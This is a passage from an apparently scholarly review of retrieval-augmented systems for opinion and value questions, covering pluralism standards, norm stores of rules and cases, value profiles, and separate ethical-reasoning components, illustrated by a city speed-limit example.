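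The forum result is the weaker one. Agrawal and colleagues report that it was statistically significant with 10, 40 and 60 retrieved passages, but not with 20, the number that produced the 18% figure. They also chose topics that they knew divided opinion, which may overstate the gain. The opinion labels may not account for all of the gain either. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the labelling, splitting the documents by topic alone gave a wider spread of sentiment than the full system did. With Mistral Large, adding the labels widened the spread.

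Five colleagues of the researchers then compared 48 pairs of answers about the forum, without knowing which system had produced each answer. Asked which answer better reflected "a diverse and holistic range of opinions", they preferred O-RAG's in 79.2% of pairs (95% confidence interval 65.0% to 89.5%). An answer could win this comparison by making a rare complaint sound common, and the researchers did not check whether readers correctly understood how opinion was split.

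O-RAG covered fewer groups of sellers than the ordinary index did. The share of revenue bands represented in the retrieved passages fell by 13.0%, from 78.3% to 68.1%, and the share of tenure groups fell by 6.9%. Agrawal and colleagues explain that the ordinary index had drawn on a wider range of sellers partly by retrieving off-topic posts. Among passages that mentioned the topic, O-RAG's coverage was higher by 9.6% for revenue and 31.6% for tenure. The explanation is reasonable, but O-RAG also retrieved more of these passages (340, compared with 238 for the ordinary index), and more passages tend to include more groups whatever the method.

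Seller forums and hotel reviews are also easier to handle than a moral dispute, because whether a guest liked the breakfast is most of their opinion of it. A bereaved parent who wants a lower speed limit and a commuter who opposes one may both write angry letters, so a system for the resident would need to label each writer's stance as well as their mood.

The test questions mostly asked what sellers or guests think. These are factual questions about people's opinions, so an answer that matches the distribution of those opinions is correct. The resident asked what the city *should* do, and it is less obvious that the most common views should get the most space in that answer.

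### Searching for every side

A system can only show a range of views if its retriever finds them. In *Open-World Evaluation for Retrieving Diverse Perspectives*, Chen and Choi (2024) tested whether retrievers do this, using the BERDS benchmark. They collected 3,208 questions, such as whether ChatGPT will do more harm than good, from opinion surveys and debate material. They paired each question with two or more perspectives, most of which GPT-4 wrote. A retriever passed a question only if its top five passages included every perspective.

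The best retriever passed on 39.5% of questions when it searched a large snapshot of the web, and on 17.9% when it searched Wikipedia. When a retriever found only one side, it was usually the side supporting the proposition in the question. Agrawal and colleagues cite a similar lean from the PIR benchmark, about 58.5% towards supporting views. Chen and Choi also found that searching with a statement for or against something brought back more passages that agreed with the statement. A resident who types "why lower speed limits are a bad idea" and a neighbour who types the opposite would therefore tend to get different passages.

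The missing views were often somewhere in the corpus. Chen and Choi pooled the top 100 passages that each of four retrievers found in the web snapshot, and the pool covered every perspective for 89% of questions. That figure is probably too high. They used a language model to match passages to perspectives, and its accuracy scores against human labels imply that about a third of its matches were wrong. With up to 400 passages per question, a few false matches could make a missing view seem present. Even so, the gap between 89% and 39.5% is large enough to suggest that retrievers leave out many views they could have found.

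Chen and Choi tried two remedies on three of the older retrievers. Diversity reranking raised the pass rate in four of eight combinations of retriever and corpus. Searching for each of several perspectives written by GPT-4 raised it in six. For one retriever on the web snapshot, the rate rose from 30.6% to 33.7%. Searching for several perspectives is safer than searching with a single draft answer, but these gains are small.

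### Three forms of pluralism

Finding every view is a different goal from finding views in proportion. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) separates the two in its general account of how an AI model could be pluralistic.

Under Overton pluralism, a model's answer contains every reasonable view. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of policies the public finds acceptable at a given time. A model with steerable pluralism can answer faithfully from a particular perspective, such as that of a road safety campaigner or a delivery driver. Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a chosen population would.

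Distributional pluralism suits a researcher who wants to simulate a survey. If 70% of residents want a lower limit, about 700 of every 1,000 answers from the model would be yes. But each resident who asked would see only one of those answers, which might give only one side. O-RAG is designed to avoid this by fitting the whole distribution into a single answer.

Sorensen and colleagues also give a reason not to rely on a model's own estimate of how opinion is split. They compared models' answers to survey questions with the public's, before and after the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In most comparisons, the trained version's answers were further from the public's. For one version of Llama 2, the distance from US answers rose from 0.37 to 0.53, where 0 is a perfect match. These models are several generations old, but a builder who wants real proportions would still do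 better to retrieve a survey.

Steering also carries the risk that a model will do it when nobody asked. *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions* compared models' answers with the opinions people gave in real discussions and found that models covered fewer of those opinions once the user had revealed a belief.

### Equal space and false balance

News recommendation researchers faced the choice between balance and proportion before builders of retrieval systems did. *Recommenders with a mission* (Vrijenhoek, Möller and colleagues, 2020) traces this choice to different theories of democracy. A participatory theory favours showing the main views in proportion to their support. A deliberative theory favours equal representation, so that citizens can weigh unfamiliar arguments. A critical theory gives extra attention to marginalised people. Vrijenhoek and colleagues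 hold that no theory is inherently better than the others and that each media company has to choose according to its mission.

The deliberative argument for equal space is that readers who are still deciding need to understand each side, and the less common side is usually less familiar. An equal quota also doesn't depend on how many documents support each side, so it still worked well when Yang and colleagues flooded a corpus with one-sided documents.

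Retrieving equal numbers of passages from each side doesn't guarantee equal prominence, since readers may pay more attention to whatever comes first. Some later measures of diversity in news recommendations therefore take rank into account, according to *Leveraging Media Frames to Improve Normative Diversity in News Recommendations* (2025). A quota also requires someone to define the sides. In a debate over lowering a speed limit, for example, a resident who wants it lowered only near schools doesn't clearly belong to either side.

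The main danger of equal space is false balance, which means presenting a settled question as an open debate. Suppose someone asks whether vaccines cause autism. A system with Yang and colleagues' quota would look for two passages claiming they do, and give those passages as much space as the research that found no link.

Models don't necessarily create false balance themselves. *Robust for the Wrong Reasons* (Cheon, 2026) tested three small open models with questions about climate change, vaccines and evolution while a simulated user expressed growing doubt. None retreated to false balance. On climate change, Llama 3.1 8B used about three times as much language asserting the scientific consensus when the user was strongly sceptical, but its rebuttals of vaccine myths became weaker. Cheon measured the responses mainly by counting certain kinds of phrase. The models had no retrieved documents,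 so the results don't show what a model would do if its five passages presented a false debate.

False balance can also affect judgement questions. Almost everyone thinks that children shouldn't work in mines, and an answer that gave half its space to the opposite view would misrepresent public opinion even if it made no factual mistakes. Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating each view along with how much support it has. They note that the models of the time were poor at this, but a system that has retrieved a survey can report the survey's figures.

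### Prevalence, and why a corpus is not a population

Agrawal and colleagues prefer to give each view space in proportion to how common it is, so that a small group doesn't look like half the public. This is their response to the worry that a system designed to show diverse opinions would amplify fringe ones. They add that filtering out fringe opinions also has a drawback, because users can't see what the filter removed.

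Matching the proportions of opinion in the population works badly when the generator receives only a few passages. If 8% of residents oppose a lower limit, five passages in favour are at a distance of 0.16 from the population, while four for and one against are at 0.24, so the closest match leaves the opponents out. With five passages, the same happens to any view held by less than 10% of people, even if they are the home carers who would lose most from longer journeys. Sorensen and colleagues also point out the opposite problem, that a harmful opinion gets plenty of space if it is popular.

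An opinion may also be more or less common in the corpus than among people. Suppose that 70% of residents want a lower limit, but opponents are angrier and write 60% of the letters to the council. A system that matched the letters perfectly would be at distance 0 from its corpus but 0.6 from the residents. Five passages all in favour would be just as far from the residents. Anyone who floods the corpus also changes the mix of opinion that the system tries to match. Agrawal and colleagues acknowledge that a corpus can be a biased sample. Their reductions of 18–48% are in distance from the corpus, so we can't tell from them whether the answers came closer to the opinions of sellers or hotel guests in general.

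A good survey would be a better target, and the corpus could then supply the reasons behind each view. But Sorensen and colleagues note that many open-ended questions have no such data. The designers of a survey also have to choose whom to ask. A survey of the city's adult residents, for example, leaves out commuters who drive in and children who walk to school.

### Strength of argument

A system could instead choose the passages with the best arguments, regardless of how many people hold each view. One letter pointing out that a lower speed limit would slow down ambulances may help the resident more than the fiftieth letter about noise. This standard also gives no advantage to a side that repeats itself.

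Someone then has to judge which arguments are strong. Without taking sides, they can check whether an argument's factual claims are true, whether its conclusion follows, and whether it answers the obvious objection. But "two deaths a year matter more than 400,000 hours of delay" is a strong argument only to someone who thinks one death matters more than 200,000 hours of delay. Ranking it above its opposite would mean answering the resident's question while choosing the passages.

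A language model may judge even the neutral part poorly. Wan and colleagues found that the models they tested responded more to a passage's relevance than to signs of its quality. Judging by tone would be worse. Vrijenhoek and colleagues describe the critical theorists' complaint that a preference for calm, rational debate excludes people who express themselves differently. For example, a parent's account of a child's death may contain no formal argument, but it can still teach the resident a lot about what is at stake.

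### Including every reasonable view

The last standard is Sorensen and colleagues' Overton pluralism, which requires every reasonable view to appear, however few people hold it. They call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population would agree". This standard includes the home carers' view and can exclude claims that have neither evidence nor popular support.

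Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, measured how well models' answers represent the range of opinion on a question. They recruited a representative US sample of 1,208 people and gave each person three of 60 questions. Participants wrote their own view, rated how well answers from eight models represented it, and voted on other participants' statements. The researchers used the votes to group participants by viewpoint. They counted a viewpoint as covered if its group rated the answer at least 4 out of 5 on average. A model's score is the average share of viewpoints it covered.

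The scores ranged from 0.35 to 0.41 out of 1. The total was only 0.687 even when a viewpoint counted as covered if any of the eight models included it. The study tested language models from early 2025, not retrieval systems, so current systems may do better, but a fair range of opinion doesn't appear by default.

How informative a score is depends on how the viewpoints are weighted. On gun control, the researchers found six viewpoints. They imagine an answer that covers only two of them, stricter laws (held by about 61% of participants) and a mixed position (about 5%). This answer scores 0.33 (2 ÷ 6) if every viewpoint counts equally, but 0.66 (0.61 + 0.05) if each is weighted by its prevalence.

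Covering more views may also make a model seem less neutral. Across seven models and 15 political questions, models that covered more views tended to get worse ratings for political slant in a separate study (a correlation of −0.41). Seven models are too few to establish a pattern, but Poole-Dayan and colleagues plausibly suggest that a bland, centrist answer can seem neutral because it leaves out minority views.

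The weakness of this standard is that somebody has to list the reasonable views. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) points out that the list depends on who proposed the views, who judged them, and what happened when the judges disagreed. The list also depends on how finely the judges divide opinion. BERDS usually has two perspectives per question, and its 39.5% would presumably be lower with six. In *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), model-written book reviews covered far more of the aspects that human reviewers discussed than of the perspectives those reviewers took. An answer can similarly mention safety, noise and delay without including everyone's view of them. And five passages can't cover six views unless at least one passage describes more than one.

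Inclusion still seems the best standard for choosing passages about a judgement question, as long as the system handles prevalence separately. The resident needs to know which considerations people raise and how many people hold each view, and the number of passages conveys the second poorly. A system could retrieve the main arguments for and against a lower limit, including the home carers', then look up a survey and report its result as a number. For the factual parts of the question, it should still weigh studies by their quality.

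### What a distribution of opinion cannot settle

Dumitru, Alexeeva and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Augmented Generation of Subjective Explanations for Socioeconomic Scenarios*, used local news to generate explanations that capture what local populations believe, and had them rated partly on how well they mimicked the real population. This is the right test for a report of beliefs, because the distribution of opinion is a fact about people, and a report can describe it accurately even if the beliefs are mistaken.

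Suppose a perfect survey finds that 70% of residents think preventing one death is worth more than 200,000 hours of travel. The system can then tell a resident that most of her neighbours would lower the limit. If she puts the value at 100,000 hours, she learns that she is in the minority, but the survey doesn't show that she is wrong.

She might still take the majority's view as evidence. In 1785, the French mathematician Condorcet proved that if people judge independently and each is more likely than not to be right, a majority is more likely to be right than any one of them. If three people each have a 60% chance of being right, their majority has a 64.8% chance. But if each has a 40% chance, the majority's chance falls to 35.2%. Residents who read the same local paper don't judge independently. McGrath's problem also applies to majorities, since nobody can independently check whether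 residents are usually right about what a life is worth.

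## Retrieving rules, values and past cases

The resident can learn from a survey how many neighbours put *v*, the number of hours of travel that one prevented death is worth, above 200,000. But people also write value judgements down as rules, and some of those rules bind the council whatever the neighbours think. A builder could put these rules in a norm store, a searchable collection of rules, value statements or decided cases kept separate from the factual corpus. The system then searches both. The factual corpus supplies the estimates of deaths and hours, and the norm store supplies a value for *v*, such as 400,000 from a ministry's official rates, which favours a lower limit.

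Using those rates to recommend a limit still means adopting the ministry's judgement. A norm store therefore moves much of the value judgement from writing the answer to choosing the store, where other people can at least inspect it.

### Rules

*Align on the Fly* (2023) describes a collection of 957,778 rules, of which 953,747 came from China's national databases of laws and regulations. The moral rules came from much smaller sources: 655 paragraphs from middle-school textbooks on morality, 2,376 entries from the guidelines of 57 companies and associations, and 1,000 everyday scenarios that people had labelled as expected, okay or unexpected behaviour. The researchers had GPT-4 explain each scenario's label and stored the explanations as rules.

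The system embedded every rule, retrieved the ones most similar to a question, and put them in the model's prompt. When a law changed, the builders could edit the stored rules without retraining the model. For legal questions, the system first looked for the name of a province or city, then searched only national laws and the laws of that region.

The researchers tested 15 models with multiple-choice questions. A model that starts with a high score has little room to gain, so the last column below gives the share of GPT-4's mistakes that retrieval removed:

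share removed = (score with rules − score without) ÷ (100 − score without)

| Test | Without rules | With rules | Gain | Mistakes removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal questions generated from the rules | 84.43 | 94.65 | 10.22 | 66% |
| Professional conduct, generated from the rules | 96.59 | 97.73 | 1.14 | 33% |
| Law exam | 57.21 | 62.25 | 5.04 | 12% |
| Basic morality | 84.62 | 86.37 | 1.75 | 11% |
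| Social norms | 56.10 | 56.55 | 0.45 | 1% |

A high starting score explains the small gain on professional conduct, where GPT-4 went from 9 mistakes to 6 in 264 questions. It can't explain why GPT-4 improved so much more on the generated legal questions than on basic morality, since its starting score was about 84 on both. On social norms, GPT-4 had the most room to improve but gained the least.

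The way the researchers made the questions explains more. For the two generated tests, they picked a rule at random, added similar rules, and had GPT-4 write a question and answer from them, so the store always contained the rule that settled each question. When the researchers skipped the search and gave GPT-4 that exact rule, it scored 97.81 on the legal questions, so the retriever had found most of the rules it needed to find. This helps someone who needs an obscure local regulation, but the tests measure whether a system can find a rule and read it. The law exam also asks candidates to apply the law to facts, and the researchers noticed that legal questions took more complex reasoning than moral ones.

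Retrieved moral rules tend to be either too general or too specific to help. One textbook rule is to give people in difficulty moral support, material help and emotional care. This adds little for GPT-4, and it can't help a council choose between pedestrians and home carers, who both have a claim to its care. At the other extreme, one social rule is about a water safety instructor who uses a raft to teach people to float. Retrieval improved some weaker models' scores on social norms (Llama 2 13B rose from 35.50 to 47.20), but another model's score fell by 3.55 points. All of these models are now several generations old.

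### Profiles of what people value

A store can also hold descriptions of what particular people value. Seo, Yuan and Bu (2025), in *ValuesRAG*, built one from the World Values Survey, using the answers of 97,221 people in many countries. The system works in four steps:

1. A language model summarises each respondent's answers on 13 topics, such as religion, trust and migration, then merges the summaries into one paragraph about that person's values.
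2. It writes a second paragraph about the respondent's country, age, sex, education, class and so on.
3. To predict how a new person would answer a question, the system compares that person's demographic paragraph with the stored ones, takes the 100 closest, reranks them and keeps three.
4. The generator reads the values of those three respondents and picks the answer that the new person would probably give.

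The search uses only who the person is, not what the question is about. Seo, Yuan and Bu tested the method on six other surveys, from Europe, the United States, China, India, Latin America and Africa, after reducing every answer to agree or disagree. These are the average shares of answers that two models predicted correctly:

| What the model received | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
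| The question alone | 50% | 51% |
| Five example answers | 51% | 51% |
| The person's demographics | 58% | 57% |
| Demographics and five examples | 57% | 57% |
| ValuesRAG | 62% | 60% |

ValuesRAG beat the other methods in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and survey. The exception was Gemini on the Latin American survey, where using demographics alone did slightly better. But on that survey ValuesRAG matched only 50% of answers with GPT-4o mini and 47% with Gemini, about what tossing a coin would achieve on agree-or-disagree questions. The comparison also omits the obvious baseline of always giving the most common answer in the person's country.

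If the resident used such a system, it would find three survey respondents who resemble her and answer as they might. It would be predicting her opinion, although she had asked for help forming one.

### Decided cases

Courts and ethics committees often reason from earlier decisions, and a norm store can hold those too. Suppose a city once built a barrier that prevents one death a year and adds 300,000 hours to journeys, and once rejected a scheme that would have prevented one death but added 500,000 hours. If both decisions were right, *v* lies between 300,000 and 500,000. Lowering the speed limit adds 200,000 hours per death prevented, so a council that stands by both decisions has reason to lower it, even if nobody has written a rule or put a number on a life.

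Feng, Chen and colleagues proposed building such collections for AI systems in *Case Repositories* (2023). They would start from questions people might ask in some field, have experts name the features that matter, use a language model to vary those features, and invite the public to judge the resulting cases. Naming the features is important because similar wording can lead a retriever to the wrong case. A decision about a motorway's speed limit shares many words with a question about Mill Road, but a motorway has no pedestrians.

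Groups may also judge the same case differently. *SPICA* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2024) stores scenarios along with different groups' preferences, and uses the differences between groups to help choose which scenarios to show the model. In a test with 120 people, all the groups rated the resulting answers slightly higher than answers produced by choosing scenarios by similarity alone, with gains of up to 0.16 points on a five-point scale.

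*What Are Human Values, and How Do We Align AI to Them?* (Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman, 2024) collects values together with the situations they suit. A chatbot interviewed people about what they would attend to in a given situation, such as advising someone about an abortion. Participants then judged whether a person who moved from one value to another in that situation would have become wiser. These judgements link the values into a "moral graph", in which the values that most people see as a gain in wisdom rank highest. In a trial with 500 Americans and three divisive questions, 89% thought the graph was fair, even if their own value hadn't come out on top. The researchers meant the graph as a target for training models, but a system could also search it by situation. The 89% figure is good evidence that people found the procedure fair, but weaker evidence that the top value is the wisest,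 since participants had to judge wisdom by the views they already held.

### Finding the norm that applies

Norms are worded more generally than the questions they apply to, so the right norm may share little vocabulary with the question. Yeste and Rosso (2026), in *More Context, Larger Models, or Moral Knowledge?*, studied how much retrieved text about values helps with recognising the values that a sentence expresses, a fairly simple task. Their store held 58 short entries that define 19 values, such as tradition and personal security, and explain how to tell similar ones apart. The retriever fetched two entries for each sentence from a set of news articles and party manifestos.

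All five models improved, by 0.013 to 0.030 on macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that counts rare values as much as common ones. The best score was only 0.314. To find out why retrieval helped, Yeste and Rosso repeated the test with two entries drawn at random. For Gemma 3 12B, a general language model, random entries barely changed the score, and retrieved entries raised it by 0.013 to 0.024 more than random ones did. For a smaller model trained on the task, random entries helped nearly as much as relevant ones, probably because the model had learned the definitions during training. A builder who relies on a general language model therefore has more to gain from a better retriever.

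Retrieval also introduced mistakes. Among the sentences whose labels changed when the smaller model received retrieved entries, 23% became exactly right and 20% stopped being right. In one article, an entry about the security of society helped the model label a minister's remark on immigration correctly. With the same entry in its input, the model then wrongly added that value to a sentence about following rules. A rule about road deaths could have a similar effect on a question mainly about fairness to home carers.

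Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *NORMCRAFT*, replaced the search with a model that writes the norms itself. They started from 610 norms from 124 countries and regions. For most of these, they had Claude write three scenarios: one in which nobody has acted yet, one in which somebody follows the norm and one in which somebody breaks it. They then trained a model to infer the norm from the scenario. When a user asks a question, this model lists the norms that seem to apply, and a second model uses them to answer. In their example, a user who asks for sunscreen advice also gets suggestions about what to wear, because of local expectations about clothing.

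On a benchmark of 483 cultural questions, Zhang and colleagues measured how many answers included at least one claim matching the norm that the benchmark's makers had in mind:

| What the answering model received | Answers with a matching norm |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 52.4% |
| Norms retrieved by keyword | 50.9% |
| Norms retrieved by embedding | 49.1% |
| Norms written by the untrained generator, shown three examples | 74.1% |
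| Norms written by the trained generator | 76.8% |

Retrieving norms directly did worse than giving no guidance on this measure and the study's other four. But the retriever could search only the norms used to train the generator, which may have included nothing relevant to many of the questions, so the result is a warning about small stores more than about retrieval in general. Most of the benefit came from having a model write out the norms before answering, and the training may have added little. When two people scored the answers to 50 of the questions, the untrained generator with three examples scored 75% and the trained one 73%, which is not a clear difference.

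Readers can see a generated norm but, unlike with a retrieved one, can't look up its source. If the generator writes that guests in some country must never refuse food, nobody can check which community holds this norm, or whether any does.

Builders could also try to infer a group's norms from how its members behave. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with made-up rules that no model could have seen in training, such as replacing the word "because" with "brimble". A newcomer model joined two others that already followed the rule. Those two shared their reasoning about exam questions only if the newcomer followed it too, and otherwise replied "No response."

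Models given only a record of earlier rounds mostly failed to learn the rule. Adding a component that looked for the rule helped, but results varied a lot with the type of rule and the model. When Wynn and colleagues gave individual members harmless habits of their own, the newcomer copied the habits along with the rule. It kept copying them even when doing so became harmful. With answers limited to 200 words and habits such as opening with a sonnet, its exam performance and its adherence to the rule both fell steeply.

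These rules were deliberately arbitrary, and the group was made up of AI models, so the results may not carry over to an office or a town, but they suggest a danger in building a norm store from emails or meeting notes. If a manager always replies within the hour, the system might record a rule that everyone must do so, even if nobody has ever been in trouble for replying the next day.

### Collections with a recognised authority

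Relying on a norm store is easier to justify when the people it serves already accept its authority. For an employee, "How much may I spend on a hotel?" is a factual question, and the answer is in the travel policy. Whether that amount is fair is a judgement question, which the policy can't settle. Similarly, if the law obliges the council to use the ministry's rates, the system can accurately report that a lower limit passes the official test. A resident may still think that the rates undervalue carers' time, and retrieving the rates again won't answer that objection.

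Even a binding rule may leave the judgement to the reader. One of the company rules in *Align on the Fly* covers gifts to employees of S&P Global, a financial information firm. Employees must consider whether accepting a gift might give the impression of improper influence, and must also follow their department's procedures. Retrieving this rule helps an employee see what to consider, but the employee must still make the decision and look up the department's procedures.

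The computer scientist Moshe Koppel, in *Post 9*, describes what happened when his laboratory, Dicta, built a tool to answer questions of Jewish law from a digital library. Rabbis wanted sources rather than answers, and it annoyed them that the tool presumed to decide. Other users went straight to the answer and skipped the sources. Dicta is rebuilding the tool around three rules:

- Every claim has to rest on an authoritative source that the user can look up.
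- The user picks the library, for example Sephardi or Ashkenazi rulings or those of a certain period, and the tool presents the full range of opinion within it.
- The tool gives no conclusion unless the user asks for one, and then only after setting out the sources.

Koppel supports the third rule because someone has to fit the sources to a particular situation, "with all its human subtleties", and he wants a person to do that. He also values study for its own sake, a religious ideal that an employee asking about hotel prices is unlikely to share. He writes as a builder of the tool and gives no figures on how many rabbis complained or how the new version performs. Still, the rabbis had the expertise to judge the tool, and the objection he reports is to its role rather than its accuracy. In their tradition, a ruling gets its authority partly from the person who gives it.

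The second rule would also change retrieval. Koppel wants the tool to retrieve nearly every relevant source in the chosen library, whereas most systems pass only the top few passages to the generator. If a library contains one dissenting ruling among forty, a search that returns only five will probably miss it.

Norms can also differ in authority, as they do in Catholic teaching. Magisterium AI, a service from Longbeard, answers questions from Church documents and cites them. A solemn definition by a council binds Catholics in a way that a pope's remark in an interview does not, but the interview may well be closer in wording to a question typed in everyday language. A norm store for Catholic teaching therefore has to record the standing of each text, and the retriever has to use it. The same requirements apply to a store of statutes, regulations and guidance notes.

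### Who chose the store

In each of its tests, *Align on the Fly* searched only the collection that the researchers had matched to that test in advance. For questions about basic morality, it searched the school textbooks but not the company guidelines. In a working system, someone has to decide whether the resident's question belongs with traffic law, council policy or general morality, and each could lead to a different answer.

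The contents also reflect choices that users may not notice. The textbooks cover what an education system has chosen to teach 13-year-olds. GPT-4 wrote the social rules as explanations of other people's labels, so some of the "established norms" are a model's own reasoning. *NORMCRAFT* has 610 norms for 124 countries and regions, or about five each, which is too few to represent the range of practice within any of them.

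If builders can edit a store without retraining, they can also quietly replace it. If the operator swapped the ministry's rates for a set that makes *v* 160,000, the system would start recommending that the city keep its current limit, and every citation would still be accurate. Publishing the store, with dates and a record of changes, would let people see the swap, but not whether the new rates were better or worse. To judge that, people usually look at whether an elected body approved the rates, whether anyone could object beforehand, and whether there is a way to appeal.

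Koppel proposes letting the user choose the store. This works well for someone who already belongs to a tradition and wants to know what it requires. It works less well for a speed limit, because the resident's choice would affect people who had no part in it. If she picks a road safety charity's principles and her neighbour picks a motoring club's, each gets a well-sourced answer, but the council still has to choose between them.

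### When two norms conflict

The decisions about the barrier and the refused scheme were consistent. If the refused scheme had involved only 150,000 hours per death, *v* would have to be above 300,000 and below 150,000, which is impossible. Retrieving both cases from the store can reveal such a conflict, but it can't determine whether the cases differ in some relevant way or, if they don't, which decision to give up.

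Legal systems have standard ways to resolve such conflicts. A higher law overrides a lower one, a later law overrides an earlier one, and a specific rule overrides a general one. These principles can conflict with each other, as when an old bylaw sets a limit for Mill Road and a newer order sets one for the whole city. Lawyers would normally apply the bylaw because it is more specific, unless the council meant the new order to replace it. A system that retrieved only the newer order would miss the conflict.

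Outside the law, norms often have no order of priority. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that *NORMCRAFT* has no explicit means of resolving conflicts between norms. Suppose a council has adopted two policies, one to take every affordable step to prevent road deaths and one to protect the length of home care visits. If nobody has ranked them, choosing between them takes a further value judgement. A retriever would in effect replace that judgement with a ranking by similarity, putting the road policy first for a resident who asked about deaths and the home care policy first for one who asked about carers.

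Conflicts of this sort are hard to detect from the text alone. The two policies don't contradict each other and clash only because slower traffic takes time away from visits. A system that compares passages for disagreement, as in Cattan and colleagues' benchmark, could reasonably label them "no conflict". Detecting the clash requires combining the norms with the facts of the case, so it is a task for the component that applies the norms.

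### From a group's values to a member's

Profiles and cultural norms describe groups, so they may be wrong about the individual who asks a question. In a further test, Seo, Yuan and Bu gave GPT-4o mini a summary of each respondent's own values, based on their answers to other questions in the survey. It correctly predicted 69% of the remaining answers, compared with 67% when it received only the person's demographics. If a summary of someone's own answers still leads to a wrong prediction about three times in ten, the values of three similar strangers are a poor basis for telling that person what to do.

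Better prediction wouldn't remove the second problem. Suppose a system could establish that 95% of people in the resident's age group and district think speed limits should stay as they are, and even that she probably agrees. As with the survey of residents, that wouldn't show that she ought to agree. She may be asking because she has begun to doubt what people around her think. If the system fitted its answer to her group, it would present the group's view to her as advice.

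Zhang and colleagues warn that systems like theirs could present a country as culturally uniform, treat a common practice as an obligation, or pass on a practice that discriminates against the person asking. They recommend presenting norms as expectations in a particular setting, and letting users challenge them or decline advice based on them. For example, a visitor can use and check the statement "people usually cover their shoulders in this temple." "You should cover your shoulders" adds a judgement. Many visitors would accept it out of politeness, but a local woman who objects to the custom doesn't have that reason to accept it, and the system may be unable to tell which of them is asking.

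Seo, Yuan and Bu also acknowledge the risk of profiling. Yet they suggest that charities could use their method to build models that match users' values and so persuade them more effectively. A system that infers what people care about from their age, religion and class could choose the arguments most likely to persuade them, without their knowing why they saw those arguments.

It matters whether the user chooses the norm store. A Sephardi Jew who selects Sephardi rulings has accepted that tradition's authority, at least for the question at hand, and can switch libraries or ignore the result, while someone whom a system matches to three survey respondents has not accepted their authority. If the answer depends on the resident's own value for *v*, the system could ask her for it or show her that the recommendation changes at 200,000 hours.

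## Adding a separate component for ethical or policy reasoning

A norm store can hold the ministry's rates or the council's policies, but some part of the system still has to apply them to the case. In an ordinary retrieval system, the generator does this in the same step as summarising the crash figures. Several research groups propose giving this job to a separate ethical reasoning component, which takes the facts and a stated set of values or policies and works out what follows from them.

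Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026) argue in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE* that a single model that turns everything it has read straight into an output mixes up what would achieve the goal with what is right or permitted. They write about AI agents that take actions, but the problem also applies to answers. If a system tells the resident that the city should lower its speed limit, nobody can see what the generator assumed about *v*, the number of hours of travel that one prevented death is worth, or whether it assumed anything at all. A home carer who thinks the answer undervalues her time has nothing specific to object to. A tester can only judge the answer as a whole, because the crash figures, values and wording are mixed together. Values that a model picked up in training without anyone writing them down may also fail in unfamiliar cases.

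If the system stores *v* separately, the council can read it, change it without altering the crash data, and hear objections to it. A tester can keep the facts fixed, vary *v*, and check that the recommendation changes when it should.

In *Ethical Reasoning over Moral Alignment*, Rao, Khandelwal and colleagues (2023) give three reasons why developers should keep particular values out of a general model. One model serves many applications and communities, whose values conflict. The datasets used to teach values favour some over others; one collection of moral stories, for instance, mostly reflects US norms. And some applications need behaviour that a general rule would forbid. For example, a model trained to end every conversation with a rude user would be useless in customer service, where people are often frustrated. Rao and colleagues conclude that models should be neutral reasoners, and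 that operators and users should supply the values.

These are good reasons for making values adjustable, but not for building a model without any. A perfectly neutral reasoner would apply even a cruel policy consistently, so an operator may still want limits that no policy can override.

### Policies in the prompt

Rao and colleagues put the values in the prompt, which has three parts: the task, an ethical policy and the user's question. A policy lists moral principles and ranks them, though it can leave some pairs unranked. An answer is "ethically consistent" if it validly resolves the question under that policy. If the policy doesn't settle the question, the model should report that no resolution is possible.

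Their main example is Monica, who did most of the work on a research paper. Her friend Aisha fell ill during the project and now asks to be first author, because otherwise she may not get into a PhD programme. A policy can address this at three levels of detail. The last column applies the same levels to the speed limit:

| Level | Monica's case | The speed limit |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Loyalty over objective impartiality | Safety over convenience |
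| 1 | Loyalty towards a friend over professional impartiality | Preventing road deaths over saving travel time |
| 0 | Loyalty towards Aisha over scientific norms of publishing | Preventing 2 deaths a year here over saving 400,000 hours |

Level 2 policies apply to many cases but are often too vague to resolve any of them. A Level 0 policy applies to only one case, and in the speed limit example, the policy is itself the answer. Rao and colleagues expect Level 1 policies to be the most useful in practice.

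Level 1 doesn't work for the resident's question. Someone who puts *v* at 100,000 hours and someone who puts it at 300,000 could both accept "preventing road deaths over saving travel time", because the ranking doesn't set how much travel time to trade for preventing a death, which is what the residents disagree about. Taken literally, the policy would favour walking pace on every street. Numerical weights don't necessarily help. *The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (2025) gives a model a profile of 60 moral values, each with an importance between 0 and 1, and asks it to judge behaviour by that profile. But scores of 0.9 for safety and 0.3 for convenience still don't determine how many hours a death is worth, so the component needs *v* itself.

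Rao and colleagues tested five OpenAI models on a small set of dilemmas, with policies that favoured one resolution or the other. GPT-4 followed the policies almost perfectly, while GPT-3 and ChatGPT did worse because they were strongly biased towards certain values. In one dilemma, ChatGPT was told that Monica cares more about other people's well-being than about professional duties. It said she might consider giving Aisha first place, but then recommended that she keep it herself. Even GPT-4 was biased towards values common in Western and English-speaking societies. These models are several generations old, but a builder would still need to check that a newer one follows policies that conflict with its biases.

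Developers can also encode values in a model's parameters. *Geometry of Values* (2026) represents rankings of two values, such as honesty over respect for autonomy, as parameter changes that developers can combine. These changes are separate from the original model, but people can't read them as they could read a sentence in a prompt.

### Checking text before it reaches the reader

*EALM* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) describes a plug-in for conversational retrieval systems, which answer questions in dialogue. The plug-in sits between the system and the user and checks retrieved or generated text without changing the rest of the system. A language model judges whether the text is acceptable according to commonsense morality, deontology (the ethics of duties and rules), justice, utilitarianism and virtue.

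These judgements can differ. In one example from Yu and colleagues, someone sells a fake painting as an original to pay for a sick mother's treatment. Annotators found this acceptable under utilitarianism and unacceptable under the other four concepts. Yu and colleagues give no rule for deciding whether a user should see a text on which the judgements differ.

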